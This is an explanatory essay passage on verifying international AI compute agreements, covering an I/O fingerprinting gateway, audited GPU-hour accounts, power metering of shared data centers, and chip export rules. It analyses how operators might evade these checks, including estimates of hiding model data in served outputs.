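An undeclared training run is of limited use if the resulting model can't leave the building or serve anyone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2026) proposes a gateway that all of a data center's outside traffic would have to pass through. The gateway computes a hash of the data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data later. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier receives only the hashes, which it timestamps.

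The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hash and re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same output. If the operator had secretly served users with an undeclared model, the recorded answers should differ from the declared model's output. The gateway records the data itself, so this method doesn't require separating mixed signals.

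The design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs. But the verifier still has to make sure that the gateway is the only way data can leave, which means monitoring the whole building for hidden transmitters and unrecorded cables.

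Nobody has built the device. The researchers simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical outside link, though they cite existing equipment that handles some of the required steps at full speed. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

The biggest leak they identify is information hidden in the answers the site sends to users. Even a careful re-run has to allow for small differences in a model's output, which leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy serving and the operator controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues reply that some recent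 serving software produces exactly the same output each time under fixed conditions, which could reduce the leak towards zero if operators had to use it and log their settings. A hundredfold reduction would increase the time needed to about eight months.

The gateway also wouldn't stop an operator from running the job, and the researchers say it needs separate checks on how the chips inside are used. On the 100-megawatt site, the 1-megawatt job would still be noticed only if it showed up in the residual or the internal network traffic.

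### Company accounts of GPU-hours

Meters and gateways cover one site at a time, but a company may train at one site and serve from another. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of all their computing, perhaps every two weeks. The accounts would divide GPU-hours by purpose, such as serving customers, checking for misuse, and doing research that makes models more capable.

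The company would record each workload in a database, with the GPU-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data. Entries for serving would include the model and transcripts of the conversations, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping them. The company would convert different chips to a common unit, use both AI and people to classify the work, and estimate how much capacity was idle. An outside auditor would verify the result, and the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities.

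This would reveal the purpose of a training run, which a power meter cannot measure. A row of chips draws the same power whether the run is for a safety study or a new product, and an agreement might treat the two very differently.

Dean and Larsen doubt that the basic version of their method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about work done on outside computers and left out of the accounts, and about capabilities research that a company classifies as something else. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% despite those incentives. That figure is a projection for a system that doesn't exist yet, so it is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

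The figure is also large compared with a single covert job. If it means 6% of all computing, a company with a million of the older chips could misreport the use of 60,000 of them. At 40% use, those chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days. On the 100-megawatt site, 6% is six times the 1-megawatt job. The accounts are better suited to their intended purpose of limiting the share of computing that goes to capabilities research, but the error matters there too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which announced the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, discusses a cap of 15%. A company that reported exactly 15% might really be at 21%.

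Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, on the same blog, that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs accounts like these, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. This is a good argument for making the accounts complete, but it doesn't show that an auditor could tell whether they are complete.

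Power meters could help an auditor check claims about idle chips without reading any code, leaving the detailed work for claims about purpose. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of a company's computing is idle. On the 100-megawatt site, that would be about 5,000 chips, which would draw 7 megawatts at full load but less than 2 megawatts if they were idling at 20–25% of full load. A difference of more than 5 megawatts would be easy to see on hall meters.

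The auditor would still depend on logs from the company's own systems. Dean and Larsen recognize that executives might lie and that employees might hide work from them. They propose publishing the accounts in documents that carry penalties for false statements, first in the safety framework that California's 2025 law requires and later in financial reports. The penalties would give a board of directors a reason to check the numbers itself, but they would be a weak deterrent if the government wanted the work hidden.

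### Tenants outside the agreement

Finer metering is more awkward when several companies share a building and only some of them have agreed to inspections. The bound on a cooperative tenant's energy use is much looser when an unmetered neighbor shares its feed, so the verifier will want a meter on the neighbor too. Hourly readings from a tenant's rows would reveal when the tenant is busy, how fast its business is growing and when it has outages. Faster readings might also reveal what kinds of programs it runs.

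Different people control each of these types of information. The landlord can agree to meters on its own feeds, although its leases may restrict what it does with the readings. It usually doesn't have records of what tenants run, and can't agree to hand them over. The Oxford gateway has the same problem in a leased building, because the operator is supposed to supply the data or encryption keys behind each hash, and a landlord wouldn't normally have its tenants' keys. Traffic records may also expose information about the tenants' customers, who haven't agreed to share it.

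A government can override some of this by making disclosure a condition of doing business. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a November 2026 US rule that requires a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule treats a data center that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the limit is about 1.1 megawatts, close to the size of the covert job in the example. But the rule depends on who rents the chips, not what they run on them, and ChinaTalk doubts the US government will enforce it.

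Disclosure between states also risks exposing secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares AI monitoring to the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they eventually signed left out underground tests. The article argues that better AI analysis will make this tradeoff harder, because it will help verifiers extract secrets from the data as well as find violations. A tenant who agrees to detailed recordings today can't know what someone will be able to learn from them in five years.

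A verifier can reduce the exposure by collecting only the detail each test needs. A daily energy figure may be enough to subtract a tenant's power from a shared total, and it reveals nothing about what happened within the day. To look for a training rhythm as well, the verifier needs several readings a second. The meter could store those under seal and give the verifier only a hash, much as the Oxford gateway does with traffic, and the tenant would release the readings only if the verifier had questions about the daily figures. However, the verifier would have no reason to request the readings if a covert job replaced the usual work without changing the tenant's daily energy use.
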